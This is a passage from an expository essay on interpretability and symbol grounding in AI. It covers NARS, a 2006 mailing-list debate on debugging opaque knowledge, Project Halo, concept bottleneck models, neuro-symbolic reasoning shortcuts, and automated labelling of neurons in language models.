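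Both relied partly on introspection. Yudkowsky also cited research showing that people's visual areas are active when they imagine things, but this does not show that an AI has to work the same way. Language models now do advanced mathematics without hand-designed senses. This counts against Yudkowsky's view that abstract thought depends on imagery, unless the models have learned something like imagery on their own.

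### NARS: meaning as experience

Pei Wang, Webmind's first paid employee, had spent much of the 1990s developing the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS. Goertzel and colleagues used it in one version of Webmind's reasoning module. NARS stores readable statements, such as *robin → bird*, which means roughly that a robin is a kind of bird. It attaches two numbers to each one:

frequency = positive evidence / all evidence

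confidence = all evidence / (all evidence + k)

Here k is a constant, usually 1. Suppose NARS has data on five kinds of bird, four of which fly, and counts each kind as one piece of evidence. The statement *bird → flyer* then has a frequency of 4/5, or 0.8, and a confidence of 5/6, or about 0.83. After 50 kinds of bird, 40 of which fly, the frequency is still 0.8 but the confidence has risen to about 0.98. The confidence never reaches 1, because new evidence could always change the frequency.

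In Wang's theory of meaning, which he called *experience-grounded semantics*, a term's meaning is its relations to other terms, as the system has experienced them. In NARS, "bird" gets its meaning from the examples of birds the system has learned, such as robins, and the categories it has learned that birds belong to, such as animals. If NARS learns about ostriches, the meaning of "bird" changes a little. The same word would have somewhat different meanings in two copies of the program with different histories.

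Hayes also thought that a symbol's meaning comes from its connections, but he wanted people to write those connections as axioms. In NARS, people write the formal language, the rules of inference and the formulas for evidence, while the system gets its statements from experience. NARS can also form new terms by combining old ones, such as a term for things that are both birds and swimmers. The notation for such a term lists its parts, which makes it exact, like the name "young_or_ill" for CIGOL's q17, but it can become long.

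Wang's theory explains how a term such as "bird" can have meaning for the system without a human interpreter, because the meaning consists of how the system has come to use the term. It does not explain what connects the term to actual birds. If the system's experience consists only of typed statements, Newman's objection still applies, because the same relations could describe something else. Wang would not see this as a failure, since he did not regard reference to outside objects as the basis of meaning. But a person checking whether the system is right about birds still needs to know that its "bird" refers to birds. Sensors could supply that connection, since their signals would become part of the system's experience.

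Wang built several working versions of NARS. A programmer can read any statement in the system and see how much evidence supports it. Predicting an answer is harder, because Wang designed NARS to work without enough time or memory to consider everything it has stored. The statements that influence an answer depend on what the system has processed recently, so a programmer can't tell from reading "bird → flyer" whether NARS will use it.

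### Loosemore's uninterpreted parameters

NARS's two numbers have a clear interpretation because Wang designed them to have one. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher with a background in cognitive science, suspected that this way of designing symbols might not scale up. In an exchange on a mailing list, Loosemore asked readers to compare two imaginary systems:

- In System 1, each statement has an explicit truth value, such as 0.9 for "I like cats". Suppose that the machinery for keeping these values up to date breaks down as the system grows.
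- In System 2, the symbols contain other parameters, which have no interpretation. A truth value exists only when a separate operation calculates it from a group of connected symbols. Suppose that only systems like this one work.

Goertzel accepted that people probably could not tune all the parameters of a general AI from outside, but he expected the AI to tune itself, with each part tuned by a slightly simpler one. When James Ratcliff, another participant, agreed with Goertzel, Loosemore answered that tuning would never turn System 1 into System 2. Tuning might produce better truth values, but it would not reveal that the system should stop storing truth values and redesign its symbols. Designers who insist on numbers they can interpret may rule out, from the start, every design that works.

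Webmind's tuning problems give this worry some support. But Loosemore shows only what would follow if explicit truth values failed at scale, and the exchange contains no example of such a failure. Language models have since shown that something like System 2 can work on a large scale, though not that System 1 must fail. They do not store a truth value for each statement, and most of their individual weights have no known interpretation, yet they can evaluate whether a statement is true when asked.

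Ratcliff replied that the two systems differed less than Loosemore suggested. System 1 might also calculate its value of 0.9 when needed, for example from "I said I like cats" at 1.0 and "I like Rosemary (a cat)" at 0.8. Both systems would have to change something if they learned that the speaker dislikes another cat, Ganji. Ratcliff insisted that people must be able to ask either system for the reasoning behind a decision, even if the answer is very long.

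System 2 could meet part of this demand by printing the truth values it calculates, but these would be results without the reasons for them. In Ratcliff's version of System 1, a person who disagrees with the 0.9 can look at the two statements behind it and dispute one of them. In System 2, the value might depend on hundreds of parameters, none of which is a claim about cats that a person could dispute.

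The two designs that became working programs, Webmind and NARS, both stored relations that a person could read one at a time:

| | Fixed by people | Left to the system | What a programmer could read | What existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's 2002 design | Code and sensory modalities | Concepts and thoughts | The code, and perhaps images produced from concepts | A written design |
| Webmind | Modules and types of node and link | Most individual nodes and links | Single links and exported rules | A slow program that was hard to tune |
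| NARS | Formal language, inference rules and evidence formulas | Statements, their numbers and compound terms | Each statement and the strength of its evidence | Several working versions |
| Loosemore's System 2 | Not specified, apart from an operation that calculates truth values | Not specified | Calculated truth values, but not the parameters behind them | A thought experiment |

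## Must knowledge be readable to be debugged?

Ratcliff also insisted on explanations when arguing with Matt Mahoney in *A question on the symbol-system hypothesis*, a November 2006 thread on the AGI mailing list. Mahoney, a computer scientist who ran a text compression benchmark, thought a general AI would know too much for anyone to inspect usefully, so people would have to test and retrain it instead. Mark Waser, another list member, objected that mistakes are much harder to correct if nobody can debug the knowledge behind them.

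Wentworth started a similar dispute in 2022 by claiming that logical and probabilistic models are no easier to interpret than neural networks. In both disputes, people who seemed to contradict each other were often talking about different parts of repairing a system.

### What a repair requires

One example is Project Halo, which both sides cited in 2006. The company Vulcan paid for this attempt to build a program that could answer science questions and explain its answers. In a pilot that began in 2002, three teams each encoded about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook by hand.

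Angele, Moench and colleagues (2003), in *Ontology-Based Query and Answering in Chemistry*, describe the system built by one team, from the company Ontoprise. One question gives an acid's concentration, M = 0.2, and its pH, 3. It asks for Ka, a number that measures how readily the acid breaks up in water. The system used two rules, the first of which finds the concentration of hydrogen ions, H:

H = 10^(−pH) = 0.001

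Ka = H × H / M = 0.001 × 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.000005

A log recorded each rule's name, the values it used and any other rule it depended on. Suppose someone had typed the second rule as H / M, so that the answer came out as 0.005. Repairing it would involve four tasks:

1. **Finding the faulty part.** According to the log, only two rules produced the answer. The value of H is correct, so the mistake is in the second rule.
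2. **Knowing what the part stands for.** Nothing in the numbers shows that H / M is wrong. A person has to know that the rule should calculate Ka, and how chemists define Ka.
3. **Predicting the effect of an edit.** Other rules may use this one, for example to rank acids by strength, and their answers would change too.
4. **Confirming the repair.** Somebody has to run the question again, along with others whose answers they already know.

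If an engineer replaced every name with a gensym, the log would still narrow the search to two rules, tests would still show whether the final answer was right, and the edit would still affect the same number of rules. But a person could no longer tell that H was correct just by reading it, because that depends directly on knowing what the symbols mean.

The Halo teams put a lot of work into the fourth task, which TEIRESIAS had largely skipped by rerunning a single case. Ontoprise's team started with about 40 textbook exercises, stored each with its expected output as an automatic test, and kept adding more. During one phase, the team raised the share of sample questions its system could handle from about 30% to about 70%, and the tests helped ensure that changes did not break what already worked. *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry* (Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2004) reports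 that another team, led by the research institute SRI International, ran a large set of tests every day, some covering single rules and others covering combinations.

For the third task, Ontoprise's team kept its basic chemical operations nearly independent of one another. An engineer who changes an operation that few others use has fewer effects to consider, whatever the operation is called.

Readable explanations could also mislead people looking for a fault. In SRI's system, engineers wrote many rules twice, once in the formal language and once in English, and Barker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the software ensured that the two matched. Ontoprise's system also used text that people had written for each important rule. With the imaginary mistake above, it would have printed the correct formula followed by the wrong result, 0.001 × 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005. Readers would have to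 do the calculation themselves to notice the problem, because checking the formula alone would not reveal it.

### Mahoney's argument from size

Mahoney estimated that a program needs about 10⁹ bits of knowledge to use language as well as a person. His figure is for the smallest program that could estimate how likely any text is to occur in human conversation. Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, cites Claude Shannon's 1950 estimate that written English contains about one bit of information per character. At that rate, 10⁹ bits is about a gigabyte of text, or a thousand books.

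Mahoney called a system's knowledge *opaque* if people gain no advantage by examining or changing its internal form instead of its training data. A single symbol is opaque in a different sense. A program that only stored a thousand books would contain only readable sentences, but its knowledge would be opaque by Mahoney's definition because its internal form would be the same as its training data.

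He accepted that people could search, sample, edit and test such a store, but thought nobody could read or know all of it. He also said the exact number didn't matter, because if an AI stores less than a human brain does, it is not a general AI, and if it stores more, no human can know everything it stores.

This does not show that the knowledge must be opaque by his definition. Nobody knows everything in a large library, but a reader can still find a mistake in a particular book. In the chemistry example, a person has to read two rules, and that number need not grow when someone adds a million rules about other subjects. Hinton's family-tree network is a small counterexample to the definition itself, because its weights, unlike its training data, showed which features it used to describe people.

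Size is a more serious obstacle to predicting the effect of an edit. Mahoney pointed out that designers usually illustrate a knowledge base with a diagram that shows only a few links per concept. But if a system has 100,000 concepts and needs 10⁹ bits, each concept will need around 10,000 links. A person could read any one of those links but would struggle to work out everything that removing it might change.

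### Does Project Halo show that readable knowledge is too expensive?

Ratcliff cited Project Halo as an example of a system that had to explain its answers. Mahoney thought it was a perfect example of why readable knowledge does not scale. He assumed that a textbook page contains 1,000 bits of information, and his calculation works out roughly as follows:

28 person-months ≈ 4,700 hours ≈ 280,000 minutes

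70 pages × 1,000 bits = 70,000 bits

280,000 minutes / 70,000 bits = 4 minutes per bit

According to Mahoney, this was 2,500 times slower than conveying the same knowledge in ordinary language.

The figure of 28 person-months is correct for SRI's team, but it covers more than typing in facts. Barker and colleagues list about 4 person-months for designing the representations, 6 for chemists to summarise the material, 15 for encoding it and 3 for writing the explanations that Ratcliff wanted.

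The assumed 1,000 bits per page is probably too low. If a thousand books contain 10⁹ bits, as Mahoney also said, each book would need a thousand pages. With a more typical 3,000 characters per page, the rate would be 80 seconds per bit. This hardly affects the comparison with ordinary language, because the team spent about 67 hours on each page and a person can read a page in about two minutes, a ratio of about 2,000.

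Angele and colleagues conclude that encoding knowledge costs "just" ten times as much as *writing* the text, a much smaller ratio. Both ratios could be right, because writing a textbook page takes far longer than reading it. Mahoney's ratio is more relevant if a machine can learn from existing books. At the time, no machine could do this well enough for Halo. In *Project Halo Update*, Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues (2010) say they chose not to use automatic reading in the next phase, partly because they expected no such method to represent the textbook accurately enough.

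The cost was still a serious problem. Xconomy's *Vulcan’s “Digital Aristotle” Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions* puts it at about $10,000 per page. At Halo's rates and Mahoney's 1,000 bits per page, 10⁹ bits would fill a million pages, cost $10 billion and take about 33,000 person-years. At 3,000 bits per page, both the cost and the labour would fall to about a third, but the labour would still be more than five times what went into Cyc. The result might not have been very good either, since the pilot systems correctly answered only 30% to 50% of the exam questions.

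So Mahoney was right that people could not affordably write a general AI's knowledge this way. But he calculated only the cost of writing knowledge, not of reading or repairing it. Winston's program, for example, built a readable concept of an arch without anyone typing it in.

Halo's next system, AURA, was meant to lower the cost by letting scientists enter knowledge themselves after about 20 hours of training. They drew diagrams of concepts, such as a cell with its parts, and the program reasoned from the same diagrams. This avoided English explanations that did not match the rules.

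Even so, an edit could do more than the scientist had asked. If the scientist marked two water molecules in a diagram as the same one, AURA would also merge their hydrogen ions and their hydroxide ions. This was usually what the scientist wanted, and it saved a lot of work. But these extra merges were partly guesses, which Gunning and colleagues say can be wrong, though rarely.

### Explaining a search result without predicting it

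Waser challenged Mahoney to name one thing that people could not understand and debug if they had enough time. Mahoney named Google, arguing that nobody could predict the results of a search, even with full access to Google's servers. Waser replied that the search engine applies a fixed procedure to a database, so anyone with both could work out exactly why it returned a given result. He thought the same would be true of an AI. Even if it made some choices at random, its internal state might show that it had given one option a 60% chance and another 40%.

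Mahoney answered that Google's database held about 10¹⁴ bits. A more powerful computer could simulate the search, but a person could not predict the simulation's outcome any better than the search's.

Waser was mostly describing how to find the cause of a result, while Mahoney was describing how to predict one. An engineer who could never have predicted a list of search results may still be able to find out why one page ranked above another, because that requires examining only the part of the database that affected those two pages. Reading all 10¹⁴ bits at one bit per second would take about three million years.

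Waser's argument is weaker for a neural network, because Waser assumed that the internal state would contain options a person could recognise, such as "turn left" and "go straight". An engineer can save a network's weights and inputs and replay every step of a decision, but the replay may consist of billions of multiplications. Without recognisable units, a complete record does little to help anyone find a faulty part.

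Mahoney compared this to examining a driver's brain cells to find out why the driver turned left. Asking the driver is more useful, because the driver can answer that they needed petrol. An AI could give similar answers, but Mahoney expected them to come from its model of language rather than from a record of its inner workings. This seriously limits their use in debugging, because a language model's explanation of how it reached an answer is sometimes wrong.

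### Correcting a system and limiting what it can do

If a robot sits in a corner instead of following an order, Mahoney advised asking it why, hoping for a sensible answer and retraining it. Waser thought it absurd to call debuggable knowledge pointless. If people can't debug what a system has learned, false beliefs will be much harder to remove and the knowledge will be harder to teach to others.

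Waser was right that this is a defect, though Mahoney did not claim that mistakes would be permanent. Retraining can correct an answer without anyone finding the faulty part, but its other effects are hard to predict, as with the ostrich and the canary, so people have to rely more on tests. Waser also said he knew of no reason why intelligence would require opacity. That is a fair challenge to Mahoney, but it doesn't show how to build a system that is both readable and generally intelligent.

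Waser's other reply was that people can often set limits on behaviour they cannot predict. Nobody can predict the path of every air molecule in a room, but everyone can be confident that the air will not all move into one half. If each of N molecules is equally likely to be in either half, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are in the left half is

(1/2)^N

For just 100 molecules, this is less than one in 10³⁰.

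This calculation depends on the molecules being independent. The parts of an AI affect one another, and users may look for the rare input that makes it misbehave, so a limit on its behaviour needs some other basis. The simplest limits do not depend on the system's knowledge. For example, a robot cannot exceed walking speed, whatever it believes, if its motors cannot drive it any faster.

Such a limit works equally well if nobody can read the robot's knowledge, so it doesn't support Waser's case for readable knowledge. It can make some wrong predictions less dangerous, but it doesn't repair anything, so the slow robot may still be sitting in the corner.

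### Searching a store that nobody can read in full

Ratcliff argued that a system's knowledge can be inspected even when there is a lot of it. Wikipedia is huge, he wrote, but anyone can look up whether poison ivy causes rashes.

People don't need to know everything in a system to check part of it. If a system stores the false claim that poison ivy is harmless as one readable entry, a search will find that entry and show what it means. But some mistakes come from a missing entry, or from several entries that are each reasonable but together lead to a false conclusion, as in Cyc's long arguments. The search also depends on readable labels, because nobody can find "poison ivy" in a knowledge base that calls it G4071.

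A neural network may have no single entry to find. Ratcliff seems to have expected something like this, since he did not think people would always be able to read an AI's knowledge as code or simple rules. He wanted to be able to show the AI some leaves, ask whether they were safe to pick up, and get an answer that a person could dispute. He also accepted that people might find it hard to change the AI's reasoning directly. His approach is close in practice to Mahoney's advice to ask and retrain, except that Ratcliff expected the answer to reflect the AI's actual reasoning.

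### Wentworth's sprinkler

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, starts with a standard example from research on cause and effect:

season → sprinkler → wet sidewalk → slippery sidewalk

season → rain → wet sidewalk

The season affects both how often people use the sprinkler and how often it rains. Either can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The diagram looks very easy to understand, but Wentworth argues that the labels do most of the work. He replaces them with random strings, and also describes a different situation that fits the same arrows:

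| Original label | With a gensym | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Season | G1 | Season |
| Sprinkler | G2 | Room temperature |
| Rain | G3 | Exercise |
| Wet sidewalk | G4 | Sleep quality |
| Slippery sidewalk | G5 | Productivity the next day |

In each case, the model calculates the probability of a complete situation in the same way:

P(G1, G2, G3, G4, G5) = P(G1) × P(G2 | G1) × P(G3 | G1) × P(G4 | G2, G3) × P(G5 | G4)

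Here P(G2 | G1) means the probability of G2 given G1. Wentworth accepts that the model does useful work and was never supposed to connect its symbols to the world, but he thinks interpretability is about making that connection. Someone who finds a node labelled "tree" still has to check that it responds to trees, just as they would for an unlabelled unit in a neural network. He suggests that the success of neural networks may be fortunate, because their lack of labels makes people's ignorance obvious.

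One commenter replied that people ground the symbols in a hand-built model when they decide how its inputs correspond to concepts. This is reasonable, since an engineer can trace the wire from a rain gauge to G3. Wentworth answered that variables in large hand-written programs often stop matching what they are supposed to represent, and that many ordinary bugs are of this kind. The changing meaning of "significance" in MYCIN's rules is a good example. But he accepted that the problem is much worse in a system of the same size that nobody wrote by hand.

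Wentworth's argument is convincing about knowing what a part stands for, but it applies much less to the rest of debugging. If the season has four values and everything else is either true or false, the sprinkler model needs only 17 probabilities. Suppose it predicts slippery sidewalks too often. Without relying on the labels, an engineer with records for G1 to G5 could compare each prediction with what happened, soon find the wrong probability, and use the arrows to help predict the effect of a repair. Changing P(G4 | G2, G3) can change the predicted frequency of G4 and G5, but not of G1, G2 or G3.

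A reviewer of Wentworth's post argued that a probabilistic model with 5 unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000 to solve the same problem. But if the models need a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, people can't really interpret either of them. The reviewer suggested a weaker title, saying that logical and probabilistic systems can be "giant inscrutable messes too".

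That is a better conclusion than Wentworth's, although the number of parts is only a rough guide, because a thousand nearly independent rules may be easier to repair than fifty that all affect one another. Wentworth did have a good reply about fair comparisons. A hand-drawn diagram with five nodes solves a much smaller problem than a neural network does, and a logical system that could do the network's work would probably have to generate most of its own structure. Mahoney gave a similar warning earlier about diagrams with only a few links per concept.

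### How the 2006 predictions have fared

In 2006 Mahoney correctly expected machines to learn to use language through statistical models trained on large amounts of text, whose contents nobody could fully know. Ratcliff could not see how neural networks alone could produce a general AI, a doubt that now looks much weaker. In a later message to the list, Mahoney still thought logic was probably not a cheaper route to general AI, and Cyc's history supports that view.

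But developers have needed far more than Mahoney's gigabyte. They now train language models on thousands of times as much text, and even a small model with a billion weights takes up 2 gigabytes if each weight uses 16 bits. His estimate could still be right, because it was for the smallest program that could do the job, and nobody knows how small that is.

Ratcliff also wrote that he would not trust an AI in business without some explanation of its answers. His standard may still be sensible, but many businesses now use language models that give fluent explanations but no reliable record of their reasoning.

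Mahoney's claim that people can do no better than change the input and watch the output fairly describes much everyday work with language models, in which developers rewrite instructions, run tests and retrain the model. But it was too strong as a claim about what is possible. Wu and colleagues, for example, found which layers of a network linked a spoken word to its surroundings, which they could not have learned from the training text.

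Neither side in 2006 made much of the possibility that an unreadable system could produce readable work. A language model can write a program that people debug in the usual way, using its names, error messages and tests. A programmer can correct a faulty line without knowing anything about the model's weights. But the model may repeat the mistake in its next program, and to prevent that, developers still have to change the model or its instructions and test it on many other tasks.

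## Can human labels be fixed to what a neural network learns?

A neural network's units don't come with names, so anyone who wants to know what a unit stands for has to label it. Researchers have tried to do this during training, by making particular units match concepts chosen in advance, and after training, by studying what the network responds to and describing it in words. Either method can produce a label that is easy to understand but doesn't correctly describe what the unit stands for.

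### Units that have to match a concept

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) wanted a radiologist to be able to ask whether a network would still predict severe arthritis if it had not detected a bone spur. An ordinary network predicts the grade of severity directly from the pixels of a knee x-ray, and may have no unit that corresponds to a bone spur. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as "bone spurs", and then predicts the grade from those concepts alone.

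To build one, an engineer takes an existing network and resizes one layer so that it has exactly one unit per concept. The training images come with people's records of both the concepts and the correct answer. If the engineer trains both parts together, training minimises

total error = error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much it matters that the units match their labels. The engineer can also train the parts in sequence, so that the concepts are fixed before the second part starts learning.

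Koh and colleagues tried this on about 36,000 knee x-rays, labelled with ten concepts that radiologists use for grading, and on about 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| | Ordinary network | Bottleneck, trained together | Bottleneck, trained in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the arthritis grade | 0.441 | 0.418 | 0.418 |
| Bird species wrong | 17.5% | 19.9% | 24.3% |
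| Bird attributes wrong | 9.3% | 3.1% | 3.4% |

The ordinary network had no units for bird attributes, so its 9.3% comes from trying to infer them from its internal activity. The named units lowered accuracy on birds but not on x-rays.

In return, people can correct the model one concept at a time. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can change the value of the bone spur unit, and the predicted grade will change with it. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy improved substantially. But each correction applies to only one image, and the network could make the same mistake on the next one.

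The obvious way to check a label is to hold back some images and compare each unit's output with people's records for them. Koh and colleagues relied on this check but warned that a skewed set of test images could hide a unit that depends on a coincidence. Their own bird data show how this might happen. The original records were noisy, so they used a majority vote. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they recorded black wings for every crow. A unit could then match the records perfectly by recognising crows, without responding to wings. A photograph of a white-winged crow would reveal this, provided that its record still listed white wings.

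There is some evidence that human labels can fail to match what a network learns. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) traced units' values back to the image and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful there.

### What else a labelled unit can carry

A unit can match its label and also carry other information. Suppose the unit for bone spurs has a value of 0.93 when a patient has a spur and mild arthritis, and 0.97 when a patient has a spur and severe arthritis. If any value above 0.5 counts as "bone spur", the unit is correct in both cases. But the second part of the network can learn to tell 0.93 from 0.97, and so infer the arthritis grade from a unit that is supposed to indicate only whether there is a spur.

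*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that such *leaked* information makes interpretations of the concepts less reliable and corrections less effective. In the example, a radiologist might set the unit to 1 to confirm a spur in a patient with mild arthritis. The second part could treat this as a sign of severe arthritis, so the radiologist's correct input would make the prediction worse.

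The title of *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) states the objection more strongly. A layer with ten units passes only ten numbers, but each number can carry more information than its label suggests. A low λ makes this easier. Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for birds, so errors in the attributes counted much less than errors in the species. They note that training both parts together lets the model change the concepts to improve its answers. Some of the drop in error from 24.3% to 19.9% could therefore come from leaked information.

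One remedy is to train the second part only on people's records of the concepts, so that it never learns to use small differences, such as that between 0.93 and 0.97. Another is to round every value to 0 or 1, but this also removes the difference between a unit with a value near 1 and one barely above the threshold.

Replacing the units' values with the true ones can reveal a leak. If the answers get worse, the second part was using something other than the labelled concepts. Comparing units with records will not reveal this, because every rounded value may be correct. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) distinguishes replacing values from editing the image itself to add or remove a concept. Editing the image tests the label more directly. If somebody removes the bone spur from an x-ray, the bone-spur unit should switch off and most other units should stay as they were.

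All these tests need people who know which concepts are present. Some newer versions don't need people to record them. A language model proposes the concepts, and CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture fits a phrase, supplies the training values. This saves a lot of labour, but the units learn to match CLIP's scores, and nobody knows how well they match the concepts until a person annotates at least a sample of the images.

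### The car that mixes up people and red lights

*Neuro-symbolic* systems combine a neural network with hand-written rules. The network predicts concepts from an image, and the rules derive a decision from the concepts. Developers usually train these systems only on the correct decisions, because labeling every concept is expensive. They hope the rules will force each concept to match its name.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, show how this can go wrong in a self-driving car. In a simple version of their example, the car has one rule:

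stop if and only if RED-LIGHT or PEDESTRIAN

Now suppose the network has learned the two concepts the wrong way round.

| In the street | Concepts the network outputs | Decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go |
| Red light only | PEDESTRIAN | Stop | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | RED-LIGHT | Stop | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop |

The car is right in all four cases. More training data of the same kind would not help, because there is no error to correct.

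The mistake becomes dangerous when engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must stop for people. If there is a pedestrian and no red light, the network outputs RED-LIGHT and the ambulance drives on. At a red light with nobody in the road, the ambulance stops because the network outputs PEDESTRIAN.

Marconato and colleagues call this a *reasoning shortcut*, in which the system reaches correct decisions through concepts that do not match their labels. The swap goes unnoticed for the same reason that DOG and CAT were interchangeable until the CHASES fact was added. Swapping the two sides of an "or" does not change its result, so nothing in the rule distinguishes a pedestrian from a red light. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts in general to symmetries of this kind.

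Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, point out two further consequences. If someone asks why the car stopped for a pedestrian, its explanation will cite a red light. And an engineer might prove mathematically that the car always stops when PEDESTRIAN is true, but this proof, though valid for the symbol, would not protect people in the road. They suspect that developers overlook the problem because names do match their intended meanings in ordinary logic programs, where the person who writes a symbol also decides when it applies. In a neuro-symbolic system, training determines when the symbol applies.

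### Counting the shortcuts

The 2023 paper also gives a way to count the possible mistakes before anyone trains a network. Call each way of translating real situations into concepts α. The number of translations that always lead to the right decision is

N = Σ_α 1[rule(α(g)) = rule(g) for every situation g in the training data]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.

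In the driving example, there are four situations and four possible outputs, so there are 4⁴ = 256 translations. An empty street has to produce "neither", because that is the only output that lets the car go. Each of the other three situations can produce any of the three outputs that stop the car:

N = 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

One of these is the intended translation, and the other 26 are shortcuts. So the rule and a complete set of correct decisions do not determine the meanings of two concepts.

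Training on the ambulance's decisions as well removes most of them. A red light alone now has to produce RED-LIGHT alone, because no other output stops the car but not the ambulance. When there is a pedestrian, with or without a red light, the output has to include PEDESTRIAN but may or may not include RED-LIGHT:

N = 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4

All four translations identify pedestrians correctly. The three remaining shortcuts are wrong about whether there is also a red light when someone is in the road, but neither rule depends on that. A third rule that did depend on it could bring the problem back.

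A few well-chosen examples are sometimes enough to fix what a network's concepts mean. Suppose a network learns to read handwritten digits only from sums, and its training data show that 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 5 and 5 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 forces it to read 5 correctly, and adding 5 + 3 = 8 then fixes the other three digits. In their 2025 overview, Marconato and colleagues report more generally that the full version of this task has no such shortcuts if the same network reads each digit separately. A rule can therefore sometimes fix the meanings of a network's concepts without direct labels for them, but only if the rule and the data together rule out every other reading.

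### How bad it gets, and what helps

Networks do learn alternatives to the intended concepts where these exist. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) tested DeepProbLog, a well-known neuro-symbolic system, on two tasks from a collection designed to expose shortcuts. It scored the concepts by F1, which combines the share of a unit's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects. A perfect unit scores 100%.

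| Task | Concept score with standard training | With one labelled example per concept |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd (handwritten digits) | 4% | 96% |
| Kand-Logic (patterns of shapes) | 25% | 94% |

With standard training, the human labels for what the network had learned in the digit task were nearly always wrong. The remedy uses each labelled example as a *prototype* with which the network compares new images. This is encouraging because labelling one example per concept takes little work. The theory behind the remedy assumes that images of the same concept form clusters inside the network, which is more plausible for digits and simple shapes than for pedestrians in the rain.

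Another remedy requires the system to rebuild the original image from its concepts. This catches the error in the digit reader above, which reads both 2 and 5 as 4, because its concepts no longer show which digit to draw. It does not catch the car's error, because a consistent swap loses no information. Other researchers train several networks and treat disagreement between them about a concept as a warning. According to the 2025 overview, finding an effective remedy that does not require much annotation is still an open problem.

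A tool called countrss can calculate the number of possible shortcuts from the rules and the data, so developers can learn in advance that a label might fail. To find out whether it has failed, someone has to check the network's concepts as well as its decisions. If the labels for red lights and pedestrians are swapped, one photograph of a pedestrian with no red light in view is enough to reveal the error, and an engineer can fix it by exchanging the labels. But if the network has learned one unit that responds to both red lights and people, relabelling cannot fix the problem, and the network needs more training.

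### GPT-4 describes GPT-2

Most large networks learn without any named concepts, so people can label their units only afterwards. In 2023, OpenAI tried to automate this by having its language model GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 of the neurons in question. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) and *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describe the procedure:

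1. GPT-2 XL processed 60,000 excerpts of text, each 64 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), while the researchers recorded how active each neuron was at each token.
2. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest activity, along with the activity at each token.
3. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to respond to.
4. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activity on text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and the real activity.

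One neuron in GPT-2, for example, was given a description about citations, and it was active on a reference to the *Testament of Moses* with its chapter and verse. More than 1,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, about one in 300, had high-scoring descriptions that accounted for most of their behaviour.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, put such descriptions to two harder tests. The first checks whether a neuron is active on all the text its description covers and no other text, so a citation neuron should respond to every citation and nothing else. The second checks whether the neuron plays the role in the model's processing that the description implies, so changing a citation neuron's activity should change how the model handles citations. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little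 or none of the expected causal effect.

The first result is unsurprising because the five excerpts, out of 60,000, show only where a neuron is most active. If the citation neuron also responded weakly to football scores and times of day, which use similar punctuation, the excerpts given to GPT-4 might include no examples of this. The second result is a different kind of failure, because a neuron can detect citations perfectly while the model relies on other neurons to act on them. Huang and colleagues also questioned whether neurons were the right units to describe, and whether ordinary language was suited to describing them.

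### Are there better units to label?

Many researchers thought neurons were the wrong units to label. A well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated things in the same ones. Researchers therefore trained *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that describe a model's activity as a combination of a few *features* from a long learned list. A feature often has a clearer pattern than a neuron, but a person or a language model still has to name it by looking at the examples that activate it most, so the label can have the same weakness as one based on the five excerpts.

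Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 project and now works at the research company Goodfire, thinks the field gave up on neurons too early. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that the OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Preliminary audits of a newer language model, Qwen3-32B, treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves. An estimated 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and improvements in how networks are built.

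On this account, many neurons that seem to detect an arbitrary mixture of patterns began with one pattern and extended to others from there. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The combination makes sense given this history, but a person who saw only the final examples might reasonably label the neuron "home improvement" and then be puzzled by the examples that don't fit.

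The essay also describes how a tool can produce a wrong label. One neuron responded to the *Titanic* and seemed to have other, unrelated jobs. In many of the seemingly unrelated cases, it was detecting that "boat" would come next. The tool's analysis didn't reveal this because it covered only the text *before* each point. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on such choices, including how much weak activity to include and what counts as one job.

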